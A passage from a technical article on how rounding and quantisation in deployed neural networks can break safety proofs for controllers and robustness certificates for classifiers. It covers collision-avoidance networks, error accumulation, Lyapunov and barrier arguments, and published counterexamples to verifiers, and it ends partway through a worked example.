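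The affected region can be wide even if δ is small. Suppose δ is 0.0001 and the difference between two scores changes by 0.001 per foot of altitude. Flips are possible within 0.2 feet of the boundary. If the difference changes by only 0.000001 per foot, flips are possible within 200 feet.

Researchers who study numerical programs call such a comparison an unstable test. *Automatic generation and verification of test-stable floating-point code* (2020) defines this as a test that comes out differently in real and floating-point arithmetic. *Robustness analysis of finite precision implementations* (2013) gives an example in which a program adds 2 to x in one branch and leaves x unchanged in the other. If x is exactly 2, the program returns 4. If rounding has raised x to 2 + u, the program takes the other branch and returns 2 + u, so an input error of u causes an output error of almost 2.

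A bound on the error in the scores therefore does not bound the error in the action. Some analysis tools assume that this problem never arises. For example, NumFuzz, the programming language in *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis*, covers conditionals only if the exact and rounded calculations take the same branch.

A proof can't require the deployed network to choose the same action as the exact network in every state. An exact ReLU network's scores change continuously, so between a region where one action scores highest and a region where another does, the top two scores must be equal somewhere. Adding bits narrows the strip around this boundary where rounding can change the action, but never removes the boundary. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert therefore ask where the action can change, and whether every action the network might choose there is safe.

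In the cruise-control example, with a closing speed of 20, a flip from braking to zero acceleration is harmless at a gap of 10, because the gap shrinks to 8 over the next cycle and the car needs only 2 to brake. At a gap of 3, the same flip leaves a gap of 1, so the car no longer has the 2 it needs and a collision is unavoidable.

### Advisories to pilots

Aircraft collision avoidance is a more realistic case. The ACAS X family of systems stores its decisions in large numerical tables, and *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) explains that researchers proposed compressing them with neural networks. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that even a heavily reduced table for horizontal manoeuvres exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

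Most of the safety research on vertical manoeuvres uses VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Their inputs are the relative altitude of the other aircraft, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, and the time until they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally. Each network scores nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at least 1,500 feet per minute", and the system issues the permitted one with the highest score. Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong advisory could send the aircraft towards the intruder.

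*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) provides a way to tell which flips matter. In the paper, a state is "safeable" for an advisory if the aircraft can follow that advisory until the next decision and still avoid a collision by then switching to the strongest climb or descent available. If a state near a decision boundary is safeable for both competing advisories, a flip between them doesn't affect safety. If it is safeable for only one, a rounding error can select the other and remove the last guaranteed way to avoid a collision. If it is safeable for no advisory, the choice comes too late to guarantee safety.

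Two advisories in the same direction can differ in safety. Julian and colleagues describe states in which climbing at 1,500 feet per minute is not safeable, but a strengthened climb at 2,500 feet per minute is. A switch between these two would look minor to the pilot.

Most of these networks have faults unrelated to rounding. Julian and colleagues ran 42,032 queries on the exact networks and found 3,957 counterexamples in which a network chose an unsafeable advisory although a safeable one existed. In one of Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer's counterexamples, the previous advisory is to climb and the network's next advisory is to descend, which leads to a near collision 6 seconds later. The networks for horizontal manoeuvres have similar problems. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) found closed-loop collisions in an early version.

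Rounding can invalidate a safety proof only for behaviour the proof covers. The two vertical networks that Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer proved safe against level-flying intruders take over after the advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend". Neither proof covers the advisory "clear of conflict", which tells the pilot that no manoeuvre is needed. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert later verified the same two networks with a bounded error included. If the later work kept this exclusion, neither result would cover a rounding error that changes an avoidance manoeuvre to "clear of conflict". This gap matters because most of Julian and colleagues' counterexamples involved that advisory.

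### Comparing the margin with the error

For a controller with a continuous output, rounding is harmless if

δ ≤ margin(x) for every state x in the invariant

If a controller picks the action with the highest computed score, that action's exact score is at most 2δ below the highest exact score. It is therefore enough to prove that, in every state x of the invariant, every action whose exact score is within 2δ of the highest is safe.

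Whether the safety proof still holds depends on the smallest margin, not the average one. If the conventional controller in *Precision Switching Schedule for Efficient Control Implementations* had a smallest margin of 0.01, the 32-bit version would pass, but the 16-bit version would not, because its error bound is 0.146. Both error bounds assume exact inputs, so the margin would also have to cover the rounding of sensor readings.

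The error bound must hold over the same states as the safety proof. Debbas and colleagues computed bounds for ten aircraft networks in small regions around a single input, extending at most about 0.1 in each direction on the networks' normalised scale. These bounds are useful for comparing methods of analysis, but a proof for the whole system would need bounds covering the whole invariant. The bounds don't need to cover states that the closed loop can never reach, and excluding those states can raise the smallest margin considerably.

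A controller that fails the comparison may still be safe, because the error bound may be too pessimistic or the actual errors may all push the output in the safe direction. If the margin is positive everywhere but too small, a tighter analysis or more bits may be enough for it to pass. If the margin is zero somewhere, as with the forward-only robot, no positive error bound can pass, and the designer has to change the controller or the envelope. Showing that a deployed controller is unsafe requires a specific input for which the code produces an unsafe action.

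## What do rounding errors do over many control steps?

A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, and every step can introduce a new rounding error. In some closed loops, these errors build up until the plant is far from the path it would have taken if the network were computed in exact arithmetic. In others, each step removes most of the earlier error. The build-up matters for a proof that compares the two paths, but not for one that considers one step at a time.

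### How errors accumulate

Let F(x, u) be the plant's next state when it is in state x and receives the action u. The exact loop follows states x(t), the deployed loop follows states y(t), and both start in the same place:

x(t+1) = F(x(t), f(x(t)))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), r(y(t)))

The distance e(t) between them changes for two reasons. First, the deployed network's output is off by up to δ. If a change of d in the action changes the next state by at most b × d, this adds at most bδ. Second, the two loops are already in different states. If one step of the exact loop multiplies the distance between any two states by at most L, the old error becomes at most L × e(t). Together,

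e(t+1) ≤ L e(t) + bδ

Starting from e(0) = 0 and applying this t times gives

e(t) ≤ bδ (1 + L + L² + ... + L^(t−1)) = bδ (L^t − 1)/(L − 1)

If L is 1, the sum is t × bδ. The table shows the bound for b = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

| L | Bound after 100 steps | Bound after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 1.01 | 0.0017 | 21 |
| 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10^37 |

With L below 1, the bound never exceeds bδ/(1 − L), however long the controller runs. With L = 1.1, the bound doubles about every seven steps. An extra bit of precision halves δ, so the bound takes only about seven more steps to reach the same size, or 0.7 seconds at ten steps a second.

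This growth does not necessarily invalidate a proof that covers a short period. The cruise-control benchmark described earlier covers 50 steps, for which L = 1.1 gives an error bound of 0.012, which would be negligible compared with a required gap of more than 10 metres. But if the controller picks the action with the highest score, the loop may have no finite L, because the action jumps at decision boundaries.

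In *Passivity and Practical Stability of Fast-Sampled Quantized Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, Anssari, Kareem and Jebur (2026) use the same kind of one-step bound for conventional digital controllers. They also include rounding errors in sensor readings, which the controller can amplify by up to its Lipschitz constant, so a controller that reacts strongly to small deviations also reacts strongly to rounding. They note that the plant's constants are often smaller when the controller samples faster, which reduces the effect of each error but adds more steps in the same period.

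### Why an invariant avoids this growth

The deployed system can be safe even when e(t) is large, because it doesn't have to follow the exact system's path. Earlier errors affect the plant's current state, but a proof with an invariant already covers that state and every other state in the set, so only the new error at each step matters. If δ is no larger than the margin at every state in the invariant, the deployed loop is safe for unlimited time, even if L is greater than 1.

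The same reasoning applies to recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one input to the next. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) certifies such networks for inputs of unlimited length. The networks are not controllers, but one of the paper's two methods is an invariant argument. The certificates cover the network in exact arithmetic. The paper explains that a proof for the 32-bit version would have to treat rounding as an additional disturbance.

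### Stability proofs under a control error

Many controllers must bring the plant to a target state and hold it there, as when a drone hovers at a fixed point. The usual proof that a controller does this relies on a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step. V is like height in a bowl with the target at the bottom.

Let D(x) be the amount by which V falls when the exact network acts in state x. The control error can shift the next state by up to bδ. If V changes by at most L_V per unit of distance, then

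V(next state) ≤ V(x) − D(x) + L_V bδ

V is therefore certain to fall only where

D(x) > L_V bδ

D is zero at the target, since the exact loop stays there, and small close to it. So for any δ above zero, V may rise in some region around the target. Let c be the highest value of V in this region. One step from inside the region can raise V to at most c + L_V bδ, and V falls outside the region. The state therefore ends up in the set where V is at most c + L_V bδ and stays there, provided the original proof covers this whole set. Control engineers call this practical stability, as opposed to asymptotic stability, in which the state converges to the target itself.

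For linear systems in continuous time, *Quantized control via locational optimization* derives a similar condition with V = xᵀPx, where P is a fixed matrix. If the controller receives the state with an error e, V falls at a rate of at least |x|² − 2|x||PBKe|, where K is the controller's gain matrix and B describes how the action affects the plant. V must therefore fall wherever |x| exceeds 2|PBKe|, and halving the error halves the radius of the region where V might not fall. Bounds of this type can be fairly tight. In simulations of three conventional control systems, including a voltage converter, Anssari and colleagues found that their bounds were less than 15% too pessimistic.

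Whether the weaker guarantee is enough depends on what surrounds the target. A drone that hovers within a millimetre of its set point is as safe as one that reaches it exactly. But if the target is a parking position that touches a wall, even a tiny deviation can cause a collision.

Proofs for neural-network controllers often don't cover the area immediately around the target, because verification runs into numerical problems there. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, trained controllers with 177 parameters for an inverted pendulum and a path-following vehicle. They exclude a small neighbourhood of the target from verification and say that the result can support practical but not asymptotic stability. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026)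 excludes a ball around the target to avoid arithmetic underflow, in which numbers become too small for the format.

*Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) proves that if such a check passes, the state still reaches a small box around the target in finite time and keeps returning to it. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) excludes a region where V is low instead of a box, which also provides some guarantees inside the region.

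None of these exclusions automatically covers the rounding in the deployed network. The verifier checks that V decreases everywhere outside the excluded region, but the decrease may be smaller than L_V bδ. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's method divides the states into cells, computes an upper bound on the change in V for each one, and accepts the cell if the bound is negative. It could be adapted fairly easily to cover the control error by requiring the bound to be below −L_V bδ. Their pendulum weighs 0.15 kilograms and is half a metre long, and the time step is 0.05 seconds, so a torque error of δ changes the next angular velocity by 1.33δ, and b is 1.33.

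### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function h that is at least zero inside the invariant and negative outside it. Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, give the margin it needs under a bounded disturbance. If h changes by at most L_h per unit of distance, their condition for a control error is

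h(F(x, f(x))) ≥ h(x) − γ(h(x)) + L_h bδ

where γ limits how fast h may fall and γ(h) is never more than h. The error can lower the next value of h by at most L_h bδ, so h(F(x, r(x))) ≥ h(x) − γ(h(x)) ≥ 0. For the robot in the corridor, h is the distance p from the wall, L_h is 1 and b is T. At the wall the condition becomes v ≤ −δ, which is the small reverse speed found earlier.

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, prove a graded version for continuous time. Their controller satisfies a strengthened barrier condition that keeps the original safe set invariant for errors up to some limit ε. If errors exceed ε, only a larger set remains invariant, and its size grows with the error. This weaker guarantee is useful if the designer left some space between the safe set and the nearest obstacle; otherwise, the larger set includes collisions.

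### A controller that never settles

Take a plant with a single state variable and the rule

x′ = 1.5x + u

where x′ is the next state. Without control, x grows by half at every step. The controller u = −x turns this into x′ = 0.5x, so x halves at every step and converges to zero. Now suppose that the machine rounds u to the nearest 0.1 and that x starts at 0.04.

| Step | x | Exact action | Rounded action | Next x |
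|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| 2 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.015 |
| 3 | −0.015 | 0.015 | 0 | −0.0225 |
| 4 | −0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0 | −0.03375 |
| 5 | −0.03375 | 0.03375 | 0 | −0.050625 |
| 6 | −0.050625 | 0.050625 | 0.1 | 0.0240625 |

Close to zero the rounded action is 0, so x never settles there. It drifts outwards until it passes 0.05 and the controller pushes it back. From −0.01 onwards, x gains a decimal place at every step, so it never returns to an earlier value. Other starting points give a repeating oscillation, which engineers call a limit cycle. For example, from 4/175, or about 0.0229, x goes to 0.0343 and 0.0514, then to the same three values with a minus sign, and then repeats.

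The Lyapunov condition bounds how far x can stray. With V = |x|, the exact controller lowers V by |x|/2 at each step, and rounding adds at most L_V b δ = 0.05, since L_V and b are 1 and δ is 0.05. V must therefore fall whenever |x| is above 0.1. Once |x| is at most 0.1, it stays there, because |x′| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.05. The formula for accumulated error gives the same limit, because L is 0.5 and 0.05/(1 − 0.5) = 0.1.

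That agreement depends on calculating L for the whole loop. Adding separate bounds for the plant and the controller would ignore that the controller counteracts the plant's drift, and would give L = 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. The error bound after ten steps would then be about 318 instead of 0.1.

*Quantization improves stabilization of dynamical systems with delayed feedback* (Stepan, Milton and Insperger, 2017) analyses the same type of system with rounding towards zero. For this example, its formula gives a band from 0.05 to 0.15 if x starts above zero, so x stays permanently on one side of the target. The width of the band is proportional to the rounding step. The paper calls the motion inside the band microchaos, because it is confined to a small region but depends sensitively on the starting state. The distance between two states that receive the same rounded action grows by a factor of 1.5 per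 step. A difference of 0.00001 can therefore grow to about 0.03 in 20 steps, which makes the exact position unpredictable, although x still stays within the band indefinitely.

Rounding can also keep a control loop bounded when the same loop would diverge in exact arithmetic. In one of Stepan and colleagues' examples, the controller overcorrects so strongly that the exact state changes sign and grows by a factor of 1.6 at every control step. With rounding, a state that starts close enough to zero stays within 1.8 rounding steps of it. A large enough disturbance would still push the state out of that range permanently.

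### Delchamps's result on unstable plants

A better control rule would not have fixed the problem in the example. In *Stabilizing a linear system with quantized state feedback*, Delchamps (1990) proved that no control strategy makes every trajectory of an unstable linear system converge to zero if the controller receives only rounded measurements of the state. If the system is not too unstable, some strategies can bring the state as close to zero as desired and keep it there for a long time. With ordinary linear feedback, however, the controlled system behaves chaotically, and its long-run behaviour differs substantially from what engineers would predict by treating rounding as random noise.

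The example helps explain why. Two states that round to zero produce the same measurement, so the controller must treat them identically. While both stay that close to zero, the distance between them grows by half at every step, so they can't both converge.

Even when the plant is stable, a quantised system can come to rest in the wrong place or keep oscillating. *Networked control systems* (2014) cites Delchamps's observation that such a system may have many fixed points and many repeating orbits, each of which attracts nearby states.

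Delchamps assumed that the rounding steps stay the same. Brockett and Liberzon (2000), in *Quantized Feedback Stabilization of Linear Systems*, showed that if the steps can change while the system runs, convergence is still possible for any system that ordinary linear feedback can stabilise. The steps can also be made finer near zero from the start. Fagnani and Zampieri, in *A symbolic approach to performance analysis of quantized feedback systems*, compare such logarithmic steps with uniform ones for a single state variable. With finitely many actions, either kind can only bring an unstable system from a larger interval into a smaller one. To shrink the interval by a factor of C, a controller needs a number of actions that grows in proportion to C if the steps are uniform, but only to the logarithm of C if they are logarithmic. The logarithmic controller takes longer to reach the smaller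 interval, though.

Floating-point steps get finer near zero, unlike the uniform steps of fixed-point outputs. In the example, a floating-point action would be −x(1 + e), which gives x′ = (0.5 − e)x, so x would keep shrinking until it reached the limits of the format. This seldom helps a neural network, because its output near the target may be a small difference between much larger terms, whose rounding errors do not shrink with x. The correct action at the target may also be nonzero. For example, Ledesma Martin and Pauli's vehicle follows a circle, so it has to keep steering even when it is exactly on course.

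Sampling can also contribute to the oscillation. Michalska and Hayward (2009), in *Quantized and Sampled Control of Linear Second Order Systems*, proved that a fixed set of control values can control any linear second-order system exactly, whatever the resolution of the sensors, if the controller reacts continuously. If it acts only at intervals, a limit cycle remains, and its size depends on the sampling rate. *Data-Driven Modeling of Global Bifurcations and Chaos in a Mechanical System* (2026) studies how delay and quantisation together affect a laboratory pendulum that has a conventional feedback controller and a pivot that moves in a circle.

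### Persistent solutions without rounding

A neural-network controller can also circle its target forever in exact arithmetic. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, looked for this behaviour in two standard simulated tasks: holding a pendulum upright and swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart. They compared deep networks with much smaller networks and with short formulas that imitate them. They used an evolutionary search to look for trajectories with especially poor results, then used a second program to try to prove that each one exists.

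They call a trajectory persistent if it stays at least a fixed distance from the target throughout a run. Some of the persistent trajectories they found are periodic orbits, which repeat forever. For the deep network on the cart task, which has two hidden layers of 400 and 300 neurons, they proved that periodic orbits exist at the time step used in training and at one close to half as long. These orbits are small oscillations around the upright position. The formulas did much worse. One published formula for the pendulum averaged −150 in the simulator it was designed for and −703 when only the simulator's numerical method changed, while the deep network's average went from −149 to −138.

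These failures come from the controllers and from how the simulator divides time into steps. The proofs use interval arithmetic to rule out rounding error as the cause of an orbit. An engineer who sees a deployed controller oscillate therefore can't assume that more bits of precision will stop the oscillation.

To follow one pendulum trajectory rigorously for 1,000 steps, Cyranka and colleagues needed at least 163 bits of precision, about three times the 53 bits of a 64-bit floating-point number. Their proofs enclose each state in intervals, which widen at every step, partly because the new intervals have to contain every state that the previous ones could lead to. With fewer bits, the intervals became too wide to prove anything. For the deep network on the cart task, they widened too much for the team to compute rigorous scores for the long trajectories. The team could still prove that the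 periodic orbits exist, because an orbit that closes on itself can be written as one system of equations for all its states, and solving these together limits the widening.

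## What failures have been found in networks already verified?

Researchers have found inputs on which a deployed network violates a property that a verifier had reported as proved. Nearly all of these counterexamples come from classifiers, mostly image classifiers. Teuber and colleagues note that work on quantised networks typically checks input-output properties and leaves out the closed loop.

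The property is usually robustness, which means that every image within a distance ε of a given image x gets the same class as x. A certificate is a verifier's statement that this holds for a particular image. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, just as a collision-avoidance network picks an advisory, so a certificate and a proof about such a controller can fail in the same way. The failure rates for classifiers don't apply to controllers, because the rates depend on how close the inputs come to a decision boundary.

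### Inputs next to a decision boundary

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard gave the first systematic demonstration of such failures in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They attacked MIPVerify, a verifier that turns the robustness question into an optimisation problem and passes it to a commercial solver. MIPVerify is designed to be complete, meaning it either proves robustness or produces a counterexample. It therefore certifies images right up to the point where robustness fails, leaving no room for rounding errors.

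One of their networks recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the other sorts the small colour photographs of the CIFAR10 dataset into ten classes. The search for a counterexample has three steps:

1. Darken a certified test image until the verifier only just certifies it. Reducing the brightness factor by another ten-millionth would lose the certificate.
2. Use the verifier to find the image within the permitted distance for which the correct class wins by the smallest amount.
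3. Add random changes of at most 2 × 10^-7 to small patches of that image, keep the changes that reduce the lead of the correct class, and repeat up to 1,000 times or until the deployed network chooses another class.

The third step works because tiny changes to the input make the rounding errors fluctuate almost at random, while the exact output hardly moves.

Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each dataset on five implementations of the network, for a total of 320 cases. They found counterexamples in 82 of them, 16 with digits and 66 with photographs. Every implementation failed at least once, although the number of failures depended on how it carried out the calculation. Many of the unsuccessful searches never got close to the boundary, partly because the verifier ran out of time in the second step. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the correct class led by less than 8.3 × 10^-7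 after that step. In 18 of these, the deployed network misclassified the image before any random changes.

The certified images in the previous experiment were artificially darkened. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) left the test images unchanged and instead adjusted the distance within which robustness was checked. For each image, they searched for a nearby image that the network classifies differently, measured the distance to it, and used a verifier to check whether the network was robust up to exactly that distance. The verifier should never certify robustness in this test. For an ordinary digit classifier with 100 hidden neurons, a verifier based on the same kind of optimisation as MIPVerify wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images (15.8%). Another verifier, β-CROWN, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images (2.6%), but on a much simpler network with one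 hidden neuron that only distinguished zeros from ones.

These percentages probably overstate the effect of rounding inside the network, because the measured distance contains a rounding error too. Jin and colleagues tested linear classifiers and found counterexamples for up to 23% of the images when they accepted the distance as ordinary software computes it. When they required a guaranteed upper limit on the distance to stay within the certified radius, the highest rate fell to 0.16%. They didn't apply this stricter test to the neural networks.

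A less precise verifier can be more reliable near the boundary. Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, which computes relatively loose bounds on the network's possible outputs. It certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones, because its loose bounds provided an unplanned safety margin.

### Counterexamples to a cautious certifier

Murray tested whether this kind of caution is enough protection, using a certifier by Tobler and colleagues. The certifier is formally verified and computes with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. It certifies an image if the highest score exceeds each of the others by more than K × ε, where K is a Lipschitz constant for the difference between the two scores. K overestimates how strongly the network reacts to changes, so the certifier rejects some images that are robust.

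Murray found counterexamples for all three image classifiers on which Tobler and colleagues had evaluated their certifier. Each counterexample pairs a certified image x with a second image x′ that lies within the certified distance of x but gets a different class. Murray searched for these pairs by starting from a test image, crossing the nearest decision boundary, and repeatedly halving the line between the points on either side. Murray collected 30 pairs per classifier in each number format and rechecked every pair in exact arithmetic.

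| Format | Certified distances with counterexamples |
|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | about 4 × 10^-4 to 9 × 10^-3 |
| 32-bit floating point | about 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6 |
| 64-bit floating point | about 10^-16 to 5 × 10^-15 |

The standard distances for these classifiers are between 0.141 and 0.3, at least 70,000 times the largest 32-bit distance in the table. Murray ran a second search at the standard distances, starting from every certified test image and looking for an image with ordinary 8-bit pixel values that the 32-bit network classifies differently. It found none on the three naturally trained networks. A counterexample would need rounding errors larger than the margin by which the image passed the certifier's test plus the amount by which K × ε overestimates the actual effect of the change. The 32-bit rounding errors were far too small for that. The search can miss counterexamples,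 so finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

For 32-bit classifiers and ordinary images, the practical risk from rounding looks very small. The evidence for this is weaker in 16-bit arithmetic, because the largest 16-bit distance in the table is only about 16 times smaller than the smallest standard distance, and Murray ran the second search in 32 bits only. A classifier's test image rarely lies next to a decision boundary, but a control loop can drive the plant towards one and keep it there for many cycles. The forward-only robot in the corridor, for example, enters the region where its margin is smallest on every run.

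Someone who controls the weights can make the exact and deployed networks differ far more, as both Murray and Szász and colleagues demonstrated.

### A property that the code does not share

Some proofs rely on a general mathematical property of a function instead of checking its values. In the earlier example from Manino and colleagues, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit code it decreases between the inputs 15 and 15.00000286.

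The cause is a change in the spacing of floating-point numbers. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000095 apart, and between 16 and 32 they are twice as far apart. Adding 1 to the larger input should give 16.00000286. This lies halfway between two numbers the format can store, and the machine rounds it up to 16.00000381. The denominator has now grown by a larger proportion than the numerator, so the quotient drops from 0.9375 to about 0.93749996, which rounds to 0.93749994. This breaks the property even though each operation is rounded correctly.

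Monotonicity makes proofs much easier. If a cruise controller never brakes less when the gap shrinks, you only need to check the largest gap in each range, where the braking is weakest. If rounding breaks monotonicity in the deployed network, the weakest braking could occur at a slightly smaller gap that nobody checked.

The drop in SoftSign's output could invalidate a proof only if the proof's margin at that point is smaller than the drop. An error bound δ that includes the rounding in the activation function would account for the drop. Manino and colleagues don't report a verified network that failed because of it.

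### Properties that fail when bits are added

*How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) showed that a property that holds for an 8-bit fixed-point network may not hold for a 10-bit version. Adding bits lowers the limit on the rounding error but can also reverse the error's direction. One of the paper's examples is 5/16, or 0.3125, which rounds to 0.5 with one fractional bit, 0.25 with two and 0.375 with three. A property that requires the value to be above 0.3 holds for the exact number, for one bit and for three bits, but fails for two.

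They then compared the exact and fixed-point versions of a digit classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. They checked whether changing each pixel by at most one grey level (two for some images) could lead to a wrong class. For the fixed-point versions, they used bit-precise verification, which models every operation of the code exactly, including rounding. They obtained answers for 244 test images at every bit width.

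| Bits | Robust only in the exact network | Robust only in the fixed-point network |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

A figure of 0.4% represents a single image. Much of the 25% at 6 bits is probably misclassification, since the 6-bit network recognised only 73.4% of the unaltered images, compared with 94.7% for the original. A designer would notice such a drop in ordinary testing, but the differences between individual images are harder to notice. Some images were robust at 7 bits but not at 9 or 10, and others at 8 bits but not at 7.

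*Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) gives more examples from one small network that identifies iris species and another that recognises images of vowels. It checked whether the predicted class stays the same throughout a region around a given input, for every bit width up to 32. For the iris network, the answer depended on the bit width in 10 of the 27 regions.

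| Region | Property holds at | Property fails at |
|---|---|---|
| Iris setosa, size 40 | 6, 7 and 9–32 bits | 8 bits |
| Iris versicolor, size 40 | 6, 8 and 12–32 bits | 7 and 9–11 bits |
| Iris setosa, size 50 | 6, 7 and 32 bits | 8–31 bits |
| Letter A, size 20 | 7–13 bits | 14–32 bits (no answer at 17 and 20) |

According to the paper, these properties are already close to failing. They hold more often when the region is slightly smaller and fail more often when it is larger, so even a minor change in the implementation can change the result. A property with a comfortable margin should give the same result at every reasonable bit width, and most of them did. But a proof for a fixed-point network covers only the format it was done for, so moving the network to hardware with more bits requires a new check.

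Average performance is a poor guide to such changes. Giacobbe and colleagues also trained a network to predict students' mathematics marks, and computed the largest possible difference between the predictions for two students who differ only in gender. This difference was 15 points with 10 bits and 22 with 6 bits, while the average prediction error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 at every width. Like many controllers, this network outputs a number instead of a class.

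Evidence from actual controllers is scarce. An earlier version of the same paper, *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2019), compared the behaviour of a network that balances an inverted pendulum at different precisions. This comparison between implementations doesn't establish that rounding broke a safety proof. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* reports verifying one safety property for all 45 networks in a standard aircraft collision avoidance benchmark, using 32-bit fixed-point arithmetic. That result is reassuring, but the property concerns only the networks' outputs, not the aircraft's motion.

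### Overflow that wraps round

Hamadouche and Hussain (2026), in *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic*, measured how much accuracy a small transformer-based digit classifier loses because of wrapping. Nobody had verified this network, so the experiment does not show a broken certificate.

The values passed between layers had a sign bit and two integer bits, so they could range from −4 to just under 4. In the simulated hardware, values outside this range wrapped round, so 4.1 became about −3.9. Hamadouche and Hussain either converted a finished 32-bit network to this format or continued its training with wrapping included. They also tested a correction that scales down all the values in a layer when their average square exceeds a limit. The accuracies below are averages over three runs, and the bracketed percentages are the share of values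 that overflowed.

| Bits | Converted after training | Trained with wrapping | Trained with wrapping and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.7% (0.83%) | 11.6% (11.7%) | 82.4% (0.012%) |
| 8 | 74.8% (0.80%) | 10.9% (13.9%) | 85.8% (0.008%) |
| 12 | 75.4% (0.79%) | 9.9% (13.6%) | 86.6% (0.009%) |

The original 32-bit network reached 89.2% accuracy, while guessing among ten digits would give about 10%. Going from 8 to 12 bits hardly helped the uncorrected networks because the extra bits all went into the fraction, leaving the range unchanged. Training with wrapping gave much worse results than simple conversion, probably because the training method treats the conversion to fixed point as if it had a slope of 1 everywhere and so doesn't account for values just above 4 turning negative.

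The experiment didn't include clipping, which most conversion schemes use, so it doesn't show how much of the damage clipping would have prevented. In the converted 8-bit network, fewer than 1% of values overflowed, yet accuracy fell by 14 percentage points. Ordinary testing would reveal a loss that large. An overflow that occurs only in a few unusual states is more dangerous in a controller, because it would barely affect average performance and a proof about the exact network would not reveal it.

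## Why can a sound verifier still be wrong about the deployed network?

A deployed network can violate a property that a verifier reported as proved for either of two reasons. The verifier may have made rounding errors that invalidate the proof, or the proof may be valid for the network in exact arithmetic while the machine computes something slightly different. More careful arithmetic in the verifier fixes only the first problem.

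### Rounding inside the verifier

Many verifiers search for a violation. They describe the network, the permitted inputs and the unsafe outputs as a system of equations and inequalities, and use a solver to check whether any numbers satisfy all of them. If none do, the network is safe. Most solvers work in floating point, so they treat a constraint as satisfied if it holds within a small tolerance, often about a millionth. Accepting a point that narrowly violates a constraint may cause a false alarm, which running the network on that point would expose. A bound that is slightly too tight is more dangerous, because the solver may discard a region that contains a real violation.

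In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot (2026) compared Gurobi, a commercial solver, with IBEX, which computes intervals guaranteed to contain a solution. On a test problem with six unknown angles, three of the angles in Gurobi's solution lay outside the corresponding IBEX intervals. The discrepancies were below 10^-13 and the problem involved sines and cosines rather than a network, so this result alone is not very worrying.

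Tsao and Talbot's test of complete verifiers is more relevant. They used nine problems from a benchmark designed to check whether verifiers give correct answers, and turned off the quick search for counterexamples that many tools run before attempting a proof. On two problems, three other tools found counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN on a CPU declared both networks safe. On a GPU, it got one of the two wrong. The GPU version of another verifier, PyRAT, got both wrong. α,β-CROWN had answered the whole benchmark correctly with its competition settings, which include the counterexample search and a different solver. Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong verdicts to rounding, although their experiment doesn't rule out other programming faults.

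### Outward rounding and exact fractions

The standard fix is the interval arithmetic described earlier, which rounds every bound outward. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) describes a sound mode that does this. The mode works only on a CPU, and users can switch it off for a faster analysis. According to Tsao and Talbot, the GPU version has no such mode because it relies on PyTorch, a library that doesn't let a program choose the rounding direction.

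Outward rounding can be slow. In the nine-problem test, the CPU version of PyRAT settled one problem within the five-minute limit. Tsao and Talbot attribute this to the time the processor spends repeatedly switching its rounding mode. Their own solver, JET, rounds outward on a GPU. It gave no wrong answers but settled only two problems, both by finding a counterexample, so it didn't prove any network safe.

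Another cure lets the solver round as it likes and checks its final argument in exact fractions. Suppose that a network's output is y = 2h, that h is at most 3, and that outputs of 7 or more are unsafe. A violation would have to satisfy

y − 2h ≤ 0, h ≤ 3 and −y ≤ −7

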